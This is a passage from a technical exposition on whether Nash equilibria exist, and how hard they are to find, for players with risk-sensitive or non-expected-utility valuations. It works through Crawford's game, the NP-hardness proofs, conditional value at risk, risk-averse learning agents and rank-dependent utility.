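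Mavronicolas and Monien then gave their own proof that the two-player problem is strongly NP-hard for players who subtract any positive multiple of the variance or of the standard deviation. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in the game are small, so the difficulty comes from the game's structure. Their theorems don't show that the problem is NP-complete, because they don't address whether it belongs to NP.

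### How Crawford's game enters the proof

The proof converts any logical formula into a game that has an equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formula is a list of clauses, each made up of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes at least one literal in every clause true. A fast test for equilibria would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability.

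Mavronicolas and Monien's players minimize costs. Subtracting each cost from 2 turns it into a payoff and leaves the variance unchanged. Both players can choose any literal, variable or clause, or either of the two strategies in a small version of Crawford's game. Column's payoffs follow the same rules as Row's with the roles exchanged, except inside Crawford's game. If the formula has *m* variables, Row's payoffs are as follows.

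| Row plays | Column plays a literal | Column plays a variable or clause | Column plays a Crawford strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a literal | 1, or 0 if the two literals contradict each other | 0 | 0 |
| a variable | 2 − *m* if the literal belongs to that variable, otherwise 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a clause | 2 − *m* if the literal is in that clause, otherwise 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a Crawford strategy | 1 | 1 | between 1 − 2δ and 1 |

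The number δ is at most ¼, and smaller if the players put a large weight on the variance. In Crawford's game, Column wins when the choices match, and the stakes are δ and 2δ.

Suppose the formula has three variables and some assignment satisfies it. Let each player choose among the three literals that this assignment makes true, with probability 1/3 each. The players never contradict each other, so both get 1 for certain. Switching to a variable would give −1 with probability 1/3 and 2 otherwise, which averages 1 and adds variance. Every clause contains at least one of the three literals, so switching to a clause averages at most 1. Switching to a Crawford strategy gives exactly 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the game has an equilibrium.

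Suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula. If the players choose the literals of some assignment, that assignment violates at least one clause, and a player who switches to that clause gets a sure 2. If one player never uses either literal of some variable, the other gets a sure 2 by playing that variable.

The remaining combinations outside Crawford's game fail because the two players' payoffs there never add up to more than 2, so at least one player averages 1 or less and can get a sure 1 from a Crawford strategy. An equilibrium in this part of the game must therefore give both players a sure 1, which only literals that never contradict each other can do. Combinations that only partly use the Crawford strategies also fail. If both players use them and at least one also uses other strategies, some player is mixing strategies with unequal means, which a best reply never does. If only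 Column uses them, they give Column a sure 1, so any other strategies Column uses must also give a sure 1, which means they are literals that never contradict Row's. Row then gets 1 against these literals and 0 against the Crawford strategies, and would do better with a Crawford strategy, which gives at least 1 − 2δ against everything.

That leaves the possibility that both players use only Crawford strategies. The construction includes Crawford's game because it has no equilibrium for these players. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had earlier used a similar construction for players who maximize expected utility. Every game has an equilibrium for such players, so the existence of an equilibrium could not depend on the formula. Conitzer and Sandholm instead asked whether an equilibrium with particular properties exists.

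### Many players with two strategies each

Mavronicolas and Monien also proved strong NP-hardness for games with many players and only two strategies each. Each player chooses one of two links, such as two servers, and loses some amount for every other player on the same link. The amount depends on the pair of players and is larger on link 2.

A player who subtracts the variance will randomize between the links only if they have equal means and equal variances. Suppose one of the others chooses link 1 with probability *p* and lowers this player's payoff by *w* when they share a link. This adds *w*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of each link, where *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both links but *w* is larger on link 2. The variances can therefore be equal only if none of the others who affect this player's payoff randomize.

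Once those players have fixed choices, equal means require the losses on link 1 to add up to the same total as those on link 2. Assigning players to links so that the totals balance for many randomizing players at once is a version of the problem of dividing lists of numbers into balanced parts, which is NP-complete.

A game of this kind can lack an equilibrium with only three players. Suppose they are arranged in a circle and each chooses one of two links. On link 1, sharing with the player behind costs 2 and sharing with the player ahead costs nothing. On link 2, sharing with the player behind costs 3 and sharing with the player ahead costs 1. In every pure outcome, some player shares a link with the player behind and would do better by switching. There is no mixed equilibrium either, because a player could randomize in equilibrium only if the other two made fixed choices, and no pair of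 fixed choices gives that player the same mean cost on both links.

### What the hardness results leave open

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026, *Computational Complexity*). The hypothesis is that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three literals. NP-hardness does not depend on it, and the new algorithm is still slower than polynomial time. With *n* variables it takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*. But a refutation removes the support for every running-time bound that assumed the hypothesis, as Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

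NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which are rare in two-player games. If the payoffs are random, then with probability 1 every equilibrium between mean–variance players is pure, so a computer can find all the equilibria, or establish that there are none, by checking every cell of the payoff table. When each player has 1,000 strategies, the table has a million cells.

The games that encode formulas contain many ties, since most of their payoffs are 0, 1, 2 or 2 − *m*. When the formula has two or more variables, all their equilibria involve mixing, so a sufficiently small random change to the payoffs removes them, and the game then has no equilibrium whether or not the formula is satisfiable. If the formula was satisfiable, the players can still choose strategies from which none of them could gain more than a tiny amount by switching. For players who ignore tiny gains, it is more useful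 to ask whether a game has a good ε-equilibrium, and the proofs for exact equilibria do not establish how hard that is to answer.

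## Does it matter how a player values their own randomizing?

In Crawford's game, Row refuses to mix because Row's own coin toss counts as a risk. Crawford, Fiat and Papadimitriou, and Mavronicolas and Monien all apply the valuation to the final lottery, which treats the player's own randomizing as chance, just like the opponent's. But a player could be wary of the opponent and not mind their own coin toss. Whether the game then has an equilibrium, and which one, depends on how we formalize this attitude.

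### One game, three answers

Let *r* be 2 again, with a Column who cares only about the average and a Row who values a lottery at its mean minus a quarter of its variance. Row plays up with probability *x* and Column plays left with probability *y*. Row can take their own randomizing into account in at least three ways:

- Whole-lottery evaluation applies the valuation to the final lottery, which includes Row's own randomizing.
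- Action-by-action evaluation applies the valuation to the lottery that each pure strategy yields, then averages the results over Row's mixed strategy.
- Opponent-only evaluation first averages the payoffs over Row's mixed strategy, separately for each choice that Column might make. It then applies the valuation to the risk that remains, which comes from Column.

Suppose both players toss fair coins. As before, up alone is worth 0.438 to Row and down alone 0.750. Whole-lottery evaluation gives Row the value of the final lottery, 0.578. Action-by-action evaluation averages the values of up and down, which gives 0.594. Under opponent-only evaluation, Row's average payoff is ½ against left and 1 against right. An even chance of these has mean 0.75 and variance 0.0625, so it is worth 0.734. If Row plays a pure strategy, all three methods give the same value.

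None of this affects Column, who is willing to mix only if *x* is 2/3. Column cannot play a pure strategy in equilibrium, because Row's best reply to a pure strategy is pure under all three evaluations, and the pure best replies form a cycle. An equilibrium therefore exists only if some mixture by Column makes *x* = 2/3 a best reply for Row.

Under whole-lottery evaluation there is no such mixture, because of the penalty for mixing. Under action-by-action evaluation the penalty disappears, and Row's value is

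*x*[*y* − ¼*y*(1 − *y*)] + (1 − *x*)[2(1 − *y*) − *y*(1 − *y*)].

This is linear in *x*, so Row is willing to play up with probability 2/3 exactly when the two brackets are equal, which happens when *y* is about 0.607. The only equilibrium is now for Row to play up with probability 2/3 and Column to play left with probability 0.607. At this same pair, the whole-lottery Row could gain 0.002 by switching.

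Under opponent-only evaluation, Row averages *x* against left and 2(1 − *x*) against right. The two differ by 3*x* − 2, so the variance is *y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 2)² and Row's value is

*xy* + 2(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) − ¼*y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 2)².

This is concave in *x*. At *x* = 2/3 the last term is flat and the slope of the rest is 3*y* − 2, so 2/3 is a best reply only if *y* is also 2/3. The only equilibrium has both probabilities at 2/3, just as if Row cared only about the average. Row's caution does change the best reply to other values of *y*. The best reply rises smoothly from 0 at *y* = 0.423 to 1 at *y* = 0.758, whereas it would jump from 0 to 1 at *y* = 2/3 if Row maximized the average.

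### Why equilibria exist in general

If players value their mixed strategies action by action and their valuations are continuous, every finite game has an equilibrium. Given the other players' strategies, let *V*ₐ be the value of the lottery that pure strategy *a* yields. A mixed strategy that uses each *a* with probability *c*ₐ is worth Σ *c*ₐ*V*ₐ. This is linear in the probabilities *c*ₐ, as expected utility is, so the best replies are the mixtures of the best pure strategies. Each *V*ₐ also changes continuously with the others' strategies, so both of Nash's proofs still work.

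The proof works whether the player likes or dislikes risk, and even if the player violates dominance, but it requires continuity. The game in which Column looked only at the worst case has no equilibrium under action-by-action evaluation either, because Column's best reply was always a single pure strategy.

Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, prove existence in a similar way for players who expect to play only once. Such a player picks the pure strategy that is most likely to turn out best, and if several strategies tie, any mixture of them is a best reply. In Crawford's game, up beats down exactly when Column plays left, so this Row is indifferent when left has probability ½. Column is indifferent when up has probability ½, so both players toss fair coins, whatever the size of *r*.

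For opponent-only evaluation, the valuation must be continuous and concave in payoffs. Concavity is the taste for diversification that makes an investor prefer half of each of two assets. Suppose a player combines two mixed strategies, *c* and *d*, half and half. Against each combination of the opponents' choices, the mixture's average payoff is halfway between those of *c* and *d*, as if the player owned half of each. Concavity therefore puts the mixture's value at or above the average of the values of *c* and *d*. The same holds for other proportions, so the player's value is concave in their own probabilities, and Debreu's theorem gives an equilibrium.

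Opponent-only evaluation thus reverses which players can prevent an equilibrium from existing. If Row adds a quarter of the variance instead of subtracting it, the last term in Row's formula changes sign and the value becomes convex in *x*. Row then never mixes, and Crawford's game has no equilibrium. Under whole-lottery evaluation, the same risk-loving Row likes mixtures, and an equilibrium always exists.

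Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, show how far this reversal extends. They compare pooling two risks with throwing a die to choose between them, and consider continuous valuations for which adding a sure amount to every payoff adds the value of that amount. Among these valuations, only multiples of the mean are concave under both pooling and randomizing. The result does not cover the fund manager who used the lower of two partners' ratings, and who was both cautious and liked mixtures, because that valuation involved square roots and does not shift with sure amounts in this way.

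### Moving first or moving second

When both players randomize, each faces a compound lottery, meaning a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. A player who evaluates the whole lottery multiplies out the probabilities and considers only the final chances, which economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought the corresponding axiom might be the critical one in their system, and they hoped for a theory without it that would allow for "a specific utility or disutility of gambling".

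*Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) drops the reduction assumption for two-player games. The players have continuous preferences over simple lotteries, strictly prefer higher payoffs, and satisfy compound independence. This last condition means that if one prize of a compound lottery is replaced with a lottery the player likes better, the player likes the new compound lottery better too. Such a player can replace each inner lottery with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is just as good, and then value the simple lottery that results.

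The players choose simultaneously, but each can picture the game as if either player moved first. A player who pictures themselves moving first thinks of their own coin as landing before the opponent chooses. Each pure strategy then leaves a lottery over the opponent's choice, and that lottery has a certainty equivalent. Tossing a coin between strategies tied for best gives that same amount for certain, and including a worse strategy shifts probability to a lower amount. The best replies are therefore all the mixtures of the best pure strategies, as under action-by-action evaluation. Dekel and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium always exists if both players see the game this way. In Crawford's game, the equilibrium is again 2/3 and 0.607.

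A player who sees themselves as moving second imagines tossing their coin after the opponent has chosen. If Column has played left, Row's coin pays 1 with probability *x*, which is worth *x* − ¼*x*(1 − *x*). If Column has played right, it pays 2 with probability 1 − *x*, which is worth 2(1 − *x*) − *x*(1 − *x*). At *x* = 2/3 these amounts are 0.611 and 0.444. Row then values the lottery that gives the first amount with probability *y* and the second with probability 1 − *y*, so the penalty for spread applies twice.

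For *x* = 2/3 to be a best reply, small changes in *x* must not help, which is true only at *y* = 0.626. There, Row's mixture is worth 0.547, but always playing up is worth 0.567. Crawford's game therefore has no equilibrium if Row imagines moving second. Under opponent-only evaluation, Row also fixes Column's choice first but then averages over the coin.

Dekel and colleagues also prove a converse. Under compound independence, a player who moves second has a convex set of best replies in every game, whatever the opponent does, only if the player maximizes expected utility. To prove this, they take any two equally good lotteries X and Y and a third lottery Z, and build a game from their payoffs. One of the player's mixed strategies amounts to a compound lottery over X and Z, while another yields the reduced mixture of the two whatever the opponent does. If the best replies are convex, the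 player must be indifferent between the compound lottery and the reduced mixture. The same holds for Y and Z. Compound independence makes the two compound lotteries equally good, so the two reduced mixtures are equally good too, which is the independence axiom.

This rules out the usual method of proof, since Kakutani's theorem needs convex sets of best replies. But a game can have an equilibrium even if some of those sets aren't convex, so this does not quite show that existence requires expected utility. Dekel and colleagues say they do not know whether it does.

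### Conditional value at risk

Banks and insurers often measure risk by conditional value at risk, the average payoff in the worst share *α* of cases. Suppose a lottery pays 1 with probability 7/12 and 0 otherwise, and *α* is ¾, or 9/12. The worst nine twelfths are made up of all five twelfths that pay 0 and four of the seven that pay 1, so the conditional value at risk is 4/9. In general, for a random payoff *X*, it is the largest value, over all numbers *z*, of

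*z* + (1/*α*) × average of min(0, *X* − *z*).

In the example the best *z* is 1, which gives 1 − (4/3)(5/12) = 4/9.

Under whole-lottery evaluation, a player's own probabilities enter this formula as the probabilities of the payoffs. For any fixed *z*, the expression is an average of fixed numbers, so it is linear in those probabilities. The formula takes the largest of these linear functions over *z*, which makes it convex, so the player values a mixture at no more than the weighted average of the values of its parts.

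Under opponent-only evaluation, the player's own probabilities enter through *X*, which is linear in them. The function min(0, *X* − *z*) is concave, so the whole expression is jointly concave in the probabilities and *z*. Maximizing over *z* preserves concavity, so the value is concave in the player's probabilities. It is also continuous, so an equilibrium always exists.

In Crawford's game with *α* = ¾, up and down are equally good for Row when Column plays left with probability 7/12, and each is then worth 4/9, or 0.444. Suppose Row plays up with probability 2/3 and evaluates the whole lottery, including their own randomizing. Row then gets 0 with probability 17/36, 1 with probability 14/36 and 2 with probability 5/36, and the average over the worst three quarters is 10/27, or 0.370. Row therefore prefers either pure strategy to the mixture, and there is no equilibrium.

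For an opponent-only Row, playing up with probability 2/3 averages 2/3 against both left and right. Any other probability lowers the average against one of them, and Row gives extra weight to the worse case. So 2/3 is a best reply whenever the probability of left is from ½ to ¾, and 2/3 paired with any probability in that range is an equilibrium.

The table gives the probability with which Column plays left in equilibrium. Row plays up with probability 2/3 in all of them.

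| How Row treats their own randomizing | Mean minus ¼ variance | Average of the worst three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-lottery | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |
| Action-by-action, or moving first | 0.607 | 0.583 |
| Opponent-only | 0.667 | anything from 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Moving second | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

The risk measure alone therefore doesn't determine whether an equilibrium exists. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2017) studies players who minimize this measure of their own costs. The first player in Dekel and colleagues' example of a game without an equilibrium uses the same measure, although the paper describes it in the economist Menahem Yaari's terms. That player sees themselves as moving second and averages the worst half of the cases. The opponent will mix only if this player mixes half and half, which is never this player's best reply.

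### Risk-averse learning agents

Researchers who design artificial agents that learn by playing each other have recently turned to risk aversion because it can make equilibria easier to compute. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) starts from convex risk measures, which come from mathematical finance. A player who uses one acts as if an imaginary adversary could replace the opponents' actual strategies *q* with any other distribution *p*, subject to a penalty *D*(*p*, *q*) for departing from *q*. The player minimizes the largest loss, net of this penalty, that the adversary can inflict.

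They define two kinds of game. In the "aggregate" kind, which uses opponent-only evaluation, the player averages over their own mixture and then faces one adversary. In the "action-dependent" kind, which uses action-by-action evaluation, each pure strategy has its own adversary. They prove that games of both kinds always have an equilibrium if *D* is continuous.

This continuity condition excludes conditional value at risk, for which the adversary faces no penalty within certain limits and cannot go beyond them. Equilibria still exist for that measure, by the proof in the previous subsection.

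Mazumdar and colleagues call it crucial that their players aren't averse to their own randomness. That is right for convex risk measures in general, but not for their main example, the entropic risk measure

(1/*τ*) log(average of *e*^(−*τX*)),

where a larger *τ* means more risk aversion. Ranking final lotteries by this measure is the same as maximizing the expected value of the utility −*e*^(−*τX*), so Nash's theorem covers whole-lottery players too. For *τ* = ½, which is close to subtracting a quarter of the variance, both whole-lottery and action-by-action evaluation put the probability of left in Crawford's game at 0.616. Opponent-only evaluation puts it at 2/3.

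An equilibrium that exists may still be hard to find, so Mazumdar and colleagues also assume bounded rationality. Each player is penalized, with weight *ε*, for playing too predictably, and therefore plays better strategies more often but never exclusively. An equilibrium between such players is called a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

For two players, they prove that simple learning procedures find such an equilibrium if the players are risk-averse and noisy enough, whatever the payoffs. With entropic risk, and the sum of −log(probability) as the penalty for predictability, the condition is *ε*₁*τ*₁*ε*₂*τ*₂ ≥ 1. Exact optimizers have *ε* = 0 and so fail this condition, which means the result gives no quick way to compute equilibria of the risk-averse game without noise.

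Enough noise, in the form of an entropy bonus, would restore existence even under whole-lottery evaluation. In Crawford's game with a quarter of the variance subtracted, the variance penalty adds at most 2 to the second derivative of Row's value in *x*, and an entropy bonus of weight *ε* subtracts at least 4*ε*. When *ε* is at least ½, Row's value is therefore concave in *x* against every strategy of Column's, and an equilibrium exists.

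Mazumdar and colleagues also report that, with suitable parameters in the tractable range, the model reproduces people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 percent. The games are variants of matching pennies, so two probabilities describe the average play in each. The model has four parameters, so a close fit is weak evidence that people reason this way.

Follow-up work extends the idea to Markov games, in which the players' choices affect how the game moves between states. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) gives a learning rule that converges in two-player games if the players discount the future heavily enough. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, use opponent-only evaluation in every state. They show that the equilibrium is unique and changes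 smoothly with the payoffs for a wider range of risk aversion and noise than in earlier results. They then prove convergence to this equilibrium for a method that updates strategies quickly and estimates of future payoffs slowly. For simplicity, they leave out the players' aversion to chance events in the environment, and they prove their results for two players.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, keep both kinds of risk but treat them separately, since the opponents' strategies change during learning and the environment does not. Their main results bound how much players can still gain by deviating while they learn, and show that small errors in estimated payoffs change the equilibrium only slightly. A rule for selecting Nash equilibria can't guarantee this. If two players get 1 for coordinating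 on one option and *a* for the other, the usual selection rules jump between the options as *a* passes 1.

Gonzales and colleagues first define a player's loss by applying the risk measure to the joint action of all players, which is whole-lottery evaluation. They then rewrite the loss in a form they call equivalent, in which the player averages over their own mixture before the adversary acts. This is opponent-only evaluation, and the table above shows that the two are not equivalent. The rest of their analysis uses the opponent-only form. They also note that their existence theory does not cover adversaries with hard limits, such as the one corresponding to conditional value at risk.

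Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Games via Coherent Risk Measures*, consider players who are unsure of the payoffs and have only a set of samples of the payoff table. For each sample, a player averages the payoff over every player's randomizing. The player then applies a risk measure, such as conditional value at risk, to these averages across samples. No player's randomizing counts as risk, so this is neither opponent-only nor action-by-action evaluation.

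The measures must be "coherent", which implies that they are concave in payoffs, and each amounts to taking the lowest average payoff over a set of possible distributions. For any one distribution, the average is linear in a player's own probabilities, and the lowest of many linear functions is concave, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Gangwani and Sinha also show that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD for three such measures. They prove that it is PPAD-complete for the wider class of games, but only because that class contains ordinary games without uncertainty.

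Their model leaves out caution about the other players. If the payoffs are known, as in Crawford's game, all samples are the same, so Row plays exactly like someone who cares only about the average payoff, however risk-averse the measure is.

### A private coin toss

Suppose Row tosses a coin in private, sees the result and then acts. By the time Row acts, the coin is no longer a risk, and Row faces only the lottery that the chosen action yields against Column. Action-by-action evaluation fits this case best. At the equilibrium with probabilities 2/3 and 0.607, up and down are each worth 0.547 to Row, so Row has no reason to go against the result of the toss.

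Opponent-only evaluation fits badly. At its equilibrium, Row's average payoff is 2/3 against either of Column's choices, so Row treats it as a sure 2/3. But the game pays 0 with probability 4/9, 1 with probability 4/9 and 2 with probability 1/9. If the coin lands on down, Row faces a lottery worth 0.444 when up is worth 0.611, and would do better to play up.

The same happens in an example of Gangwani and Sinha. Two players each get 1 if they match in one state of the world or don't match in the other, and they know only that each state has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If one player chooses by tossing a fair coin, the average payoff is ½ in both states. Once the coin has landed, that player is left with a pure strategy, which is worth 0.3 if the other player has also chosen a pure strategy.

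Mazumdar and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that work on risk-sensitive control usually counts only randomness outside the decision-maker's control as risk. This is a good reason not to penalize a player's own coin toss, but action-by-action evaluation also avoids that penalty. It does not justify treating the toss as insurance against the opponent, as opponent-only evaluation does. Treating it as insurance makes sense if Row can actually divide the stake. For example, if a rival can block only one of two roads, a firm that sends two thirds of its vans by one and a third by the other receives something close to the average payoff.

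Evaluating the lottery as a whole suits a player who commits before the coin toss, for example by handing the choice to a machine. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (2020) distinguishes the device a player chooses from the other players' conjectures about which device it is. Without a device, the player must want to carry out whichever action the coin selects. Dekel and colleagues compare three accounts of when a player would want to do so.

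One proposal, from the economist Mark Machina, is that the player goes on counting risks already borne, so that a choice is worth the same after the toss as it was in the original plan. The player then always follows through on the plan. The drawback is that we can no longer work out the player's later choices from the rest of the game alone, which is how game theorists normally analyze games with several moves.

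In another model, from Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, the player applies the same whole-lottery valuation again after the toss. A player with quasi-convex preferences follows through in any equilibrium, because every pure strategy in a best reply is also a best reply, but an equilibrium may not exist for such players. A player who likes mixtures, like the Even who could pass, may want to toss again. If players consider only the strategies they would carry out, an equilibrium is guaranteed only under betweenness.

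The remaining account assumes compound independence and a player who sees themselves as moving first. An equilibrium then always exists, and the player always carries out the action their randomizing selects, whatever their attitude to mixtures. However, the player can value two gambles differently even when both give the same final chances of each outcome. In the worked example, tossing the coin and then facing Column is worth 0.547 to Row, but a single lottery with the same chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth 0.546.

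## Which valuations preserve equilibrium?

Suppose that players evaluate whole lotteries, including the randomness from their own strategies. If every player's valuation is continuous in the probabilities and quasi-concave, Debreu's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game.

### Averages and spread

Expected utility preserves equilibrium, and so does any valuation that ranks lotteries in the same order, such as a certainty equivalent or the entropic risk measure.

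An equilibrium also always exists when players maximize their probability of reaching a threshold payoff, since this is a special case of maximizing expected utility. Each player's utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, but a finite game fixes the payoffs in advance, so only the probabilities vary, and the valuation is continuous in them.

Betweenness preferences are quasi-concave by definition, so they need only be continuous.

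The variance is concave in the probabilities, so the mean plus any positive multiple of the variance also preserves equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou note that the standard deviation works equally well. Subtracting the variance or the standard deviation instead makes the valuation convex, and Crawford's game with *r* = 2 then has no equilibrium.

### Guaranteed amounts and extreme payoffs

Fiat and Papadimitriou list two further valuations for which Nash's theorem fails, and point out that neither is concave or strictly convex. Both are quasi-concave, but the theorem fails for them because they are not continuous.

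One of these players maximizes the amount they are at least 95 percent sure of getting. If two lotteries each give 10 dollars or more with probability at least 95 percent, every mixture of them does too, so a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts. But if a lottery gives 10 dollars with probability 95 percent and nothing otherwise, a slight fall in that probability cuts its value from 10 to 0. Because of such jumps, a game with this player may have no equilibrium, a problem that never arises from the threshold player, who maximizes the probability of getting a fixed amount.

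The jump does not rule out an equilibrium in Crawford's game itself. Let *r* be 2 again, and suppose Row cares about the average payoff, while Column judges a strategy by the loss it will not exceed with 95 percent probability. If Column plays left with probability 2/3, Row is indifferent. If Row plays up with probability 0.9, Column loses 2 only one time in thirty, so Column can be 95 percent sure of losing no more than 1. No strategy would make Column 95 percent sure of losing nothing, so this is an equilibrium.

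The equilibrium disappears if we add two players who play a version of matching pennies with each other. We choose their payoffs so that in their only equilibrium one of them plays heads with probability exactly 1/20, and Column loses 10 whenever that happens. These losses make up the whole 5 percent of outcomes that Column can ignore, so Column can be 95 percent sure of an amount only if every other outcome gives at least that much. Column therefore behaves like the player who looked only at the worst payoff. As before, Column plays right if Row is certain to play up and left otherwise, so there is no equilibrium.

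The other player values a lottery at the average of its best and worst payoffs. The value of a mixture then always lies between the values of its parts. Suppose that lottery A has a higher best payoff than lottery B. If A also has the lower worst payoff, a mixture has the same extremes as A and is worth the same. If B has the lower worst payoff, the mixture combines A's best with B's worst, so it is worth no more than A and no less than B. But a one-in-a-million chance of the best or worst payoff counts as much as an even chance. In Crawford's game with *r* = 2, this Column values left at −½ and right at −1 whenever Row mixes, but prefers right if Row plays up for certain, so the players' best responses cycle as before.

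Continuity and quasi-concavity together are enough for an equilibrium to exist, but continuity isn't always needed. Suppose a player cares only about the best payoff that has positive probability. Playing every pure strategy with positive probability is then always a best reply, because it always gives the best achievable payoff some chance of occurring. If the other players' valuations are continuous and quasi-concave, we can fix this player's strategy at equal probabilities and find an equilibrium among the others.

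### Rank-dependent utility

In the early 1980s, the economist John Quiggin proposed a valuation that adjusts the weight of each payoff according to its rank among the possible payoffs. It can explain reversals like those Allais described, and players who use it still respect dominance.

The idea is easiest to see from an ordinary average. If the possible payoffs are 0, 1 and 2, the mean is the probability of getting at least 1 plus the probability of getting 2. Each term is a step up in payoff times the chance of climbing that step. Rank-dependent utility replaces payoffs with utilities and passes each chance through a weighting function *w*. With payoffs *x*₀ < *x*₁ < … < *x*ₙ, the value of a lottery is

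*u*(*x*₀) + Σₖ [*u*(*x*ₖ) − *u*(*x*ₖ₋₁)] × *w*(probability of at least *x*ₖ).

The function *w* rises continuously from *w*(0) = 0 to *w*(1) = 1. If *w*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility.

The probability of getting at least *x*ₖ is linear in the player's own mixed strategy, and the utility steps are positive. If *w* is concave, the sum is therefore concave in the player's probabilities, and an equilibrium always exists. If *w* is convex, the sum is convex. A convex *w* expresses pessimism because it shrinks the chance of doing well. With *w*(*p*) = *p*², for example, a player whose utility equals the payoff values an even chance of 1 or 0 at only ¼.

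The table shows three such players as Row in Crawford's game, where *r* = 2 and Column cares about the average. Column is willing to mix only if Row plays up with probability 2/3.

| Weighting function | Probability of left at which up and down tie | Value of up or down there | Value of playing up with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*p* | 0.800 | 0.894 | 1.033 |
| *p* | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
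| *p*² | 0.586 | 0.343 | 0.298 |

If Column plays left with probability 0.8, the best reply of the Row who weights by √*p* is to play up with probability 2/3, so this pair is an equilibrium. With the pessimistic Row, who always prefers a pure strategy, the game has no equilibrium. Ritzberger (1996) showed in *On Games under Expected Utility with Rank Dependent Probabilities* that equilibria can fail to exist for players of this kind. Conditional value at risk is a special case with a convex *w*, which stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly to 1.

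Among smooth weighting functions, only the concave ones make the valuation quasi-concave whatever the payoffs. Suppose *w*(*p*) = *p*² and the payoffs are 0, 9 and 20. An even chance of 20 or nothing is worth 20 × 0.25 = 5. A lottery that gives 20 with probability 0.4, 9 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise is worth 9 × 0.36 + 11 × 0.16, which is also 5. A fair coin toss between the two lotteries is worth 4.95, less than either. This calculation uses only the values of *w* between 0.4 and 0.6, so *w* need not be convex elsewhere. For any smooth *w* that curves upward around some probability, we can choose lotteries close to that probability and adjust the two utility steps (here 9 and 11) until the lotteries tie, and every mixture of them is then worse.

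This leaves little room for caution. A player with a concave *w* that is not a straight line gives an even chance of winning more than half the weight, and so accepts small enough fair bets, however curved their utility for money. Chew Soo Hong, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that a rank-dependent player dislikes every spread of payoffs that leaves the mean unchanged only if *w* is convex. If the player is also quasi-concave, *w* must be concave too, and therefore a straight line. Within this family, then, expected utility is the only valuation that combines this kind of risk aversion with a guaranteed equilibrium. The fund manager who used the lower of two partners' ratings had both, but that valuation isn't rank-dependent.

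### Cumulative prospect theory

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory (1992) is the best-known descriptive theory of this type. It measures payoffs as gains and losses from a reference point and weights probabilities with one function for gains and another for losses. Experiments suggest that people exaggerate small chances of extreme payoffs and are less sensitive to changes in mid-range probabilities. The usual curve for gains is therefore concave near 0 and convex near 1. A typical form is *w*(*p*) = exp(−√(−ln *p*)), which turns a 1 percent chance into about 12 percent and a 99 percent chance into about 90 percent.

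Such a player likes some mixtures and dislikes others. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* gives a two-by-two game with no equilibrium. Row uses this weighting function and takes the payoffs themselves as utilities, while Column maximizes the average payoff. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
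| Row plays up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays down | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

Column is willing to mix only if Row plays up with probability one half, which Row never does. If Column plays right with probability below 0.34, Row's best reply is up. If Column plays right with a higher probability, Row's best reply is to play up with probability at most 0.004 and down otherwise.

That tiny chance of up is worthwhile because of the exaggerated weights. When right has probability 0.34, always playing down is worth 2.05 to Row. Adding a 0.4 percent chance of up creates a 0.26 percent chance of winning 4, to which Row gives a weight of about 9 percent. Row is then no longer certain of winning at least 1, but the weight on doing so falls by less than 4 percent. This mixture is worth 2.10, the same as always playing up, while an even mixture is worth only 2.05. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium either,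 since the best replies form a cycle.

For losses, the weighting function must be convex instead of concave. The theory weights the chance of doing at least as badly as each loss and multiplies the result by a negative utility step, so a concave function makes the player dislike mixing losses.

The same work proves that a player with these preferences satisfies betweenness only if they maximize expected utility. The theorem assumes that the weighting function is continuous and strictly increasing, and it would be false without that assumption. The valuations based on a 95 percent guarantee and on the best and worst payoffs are also rank-dependent, but their weighting functions jump. As calculated above, both always give a mixture a value between the values of its parts.

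### Projective expected utility

A more unusual proposal borrows its mathematics from quantum mechanics. La Mura (2008), in *Projective Expected Utility*, represents a lottery by the square roots of its probabilities, which form a vector of length 1. The value is a quadratic expression in these square roots. Written out in probabilities, it is

Σᵢ *U*ᵢᵢ*p*ᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ *U*ᵢⱼ√(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ).

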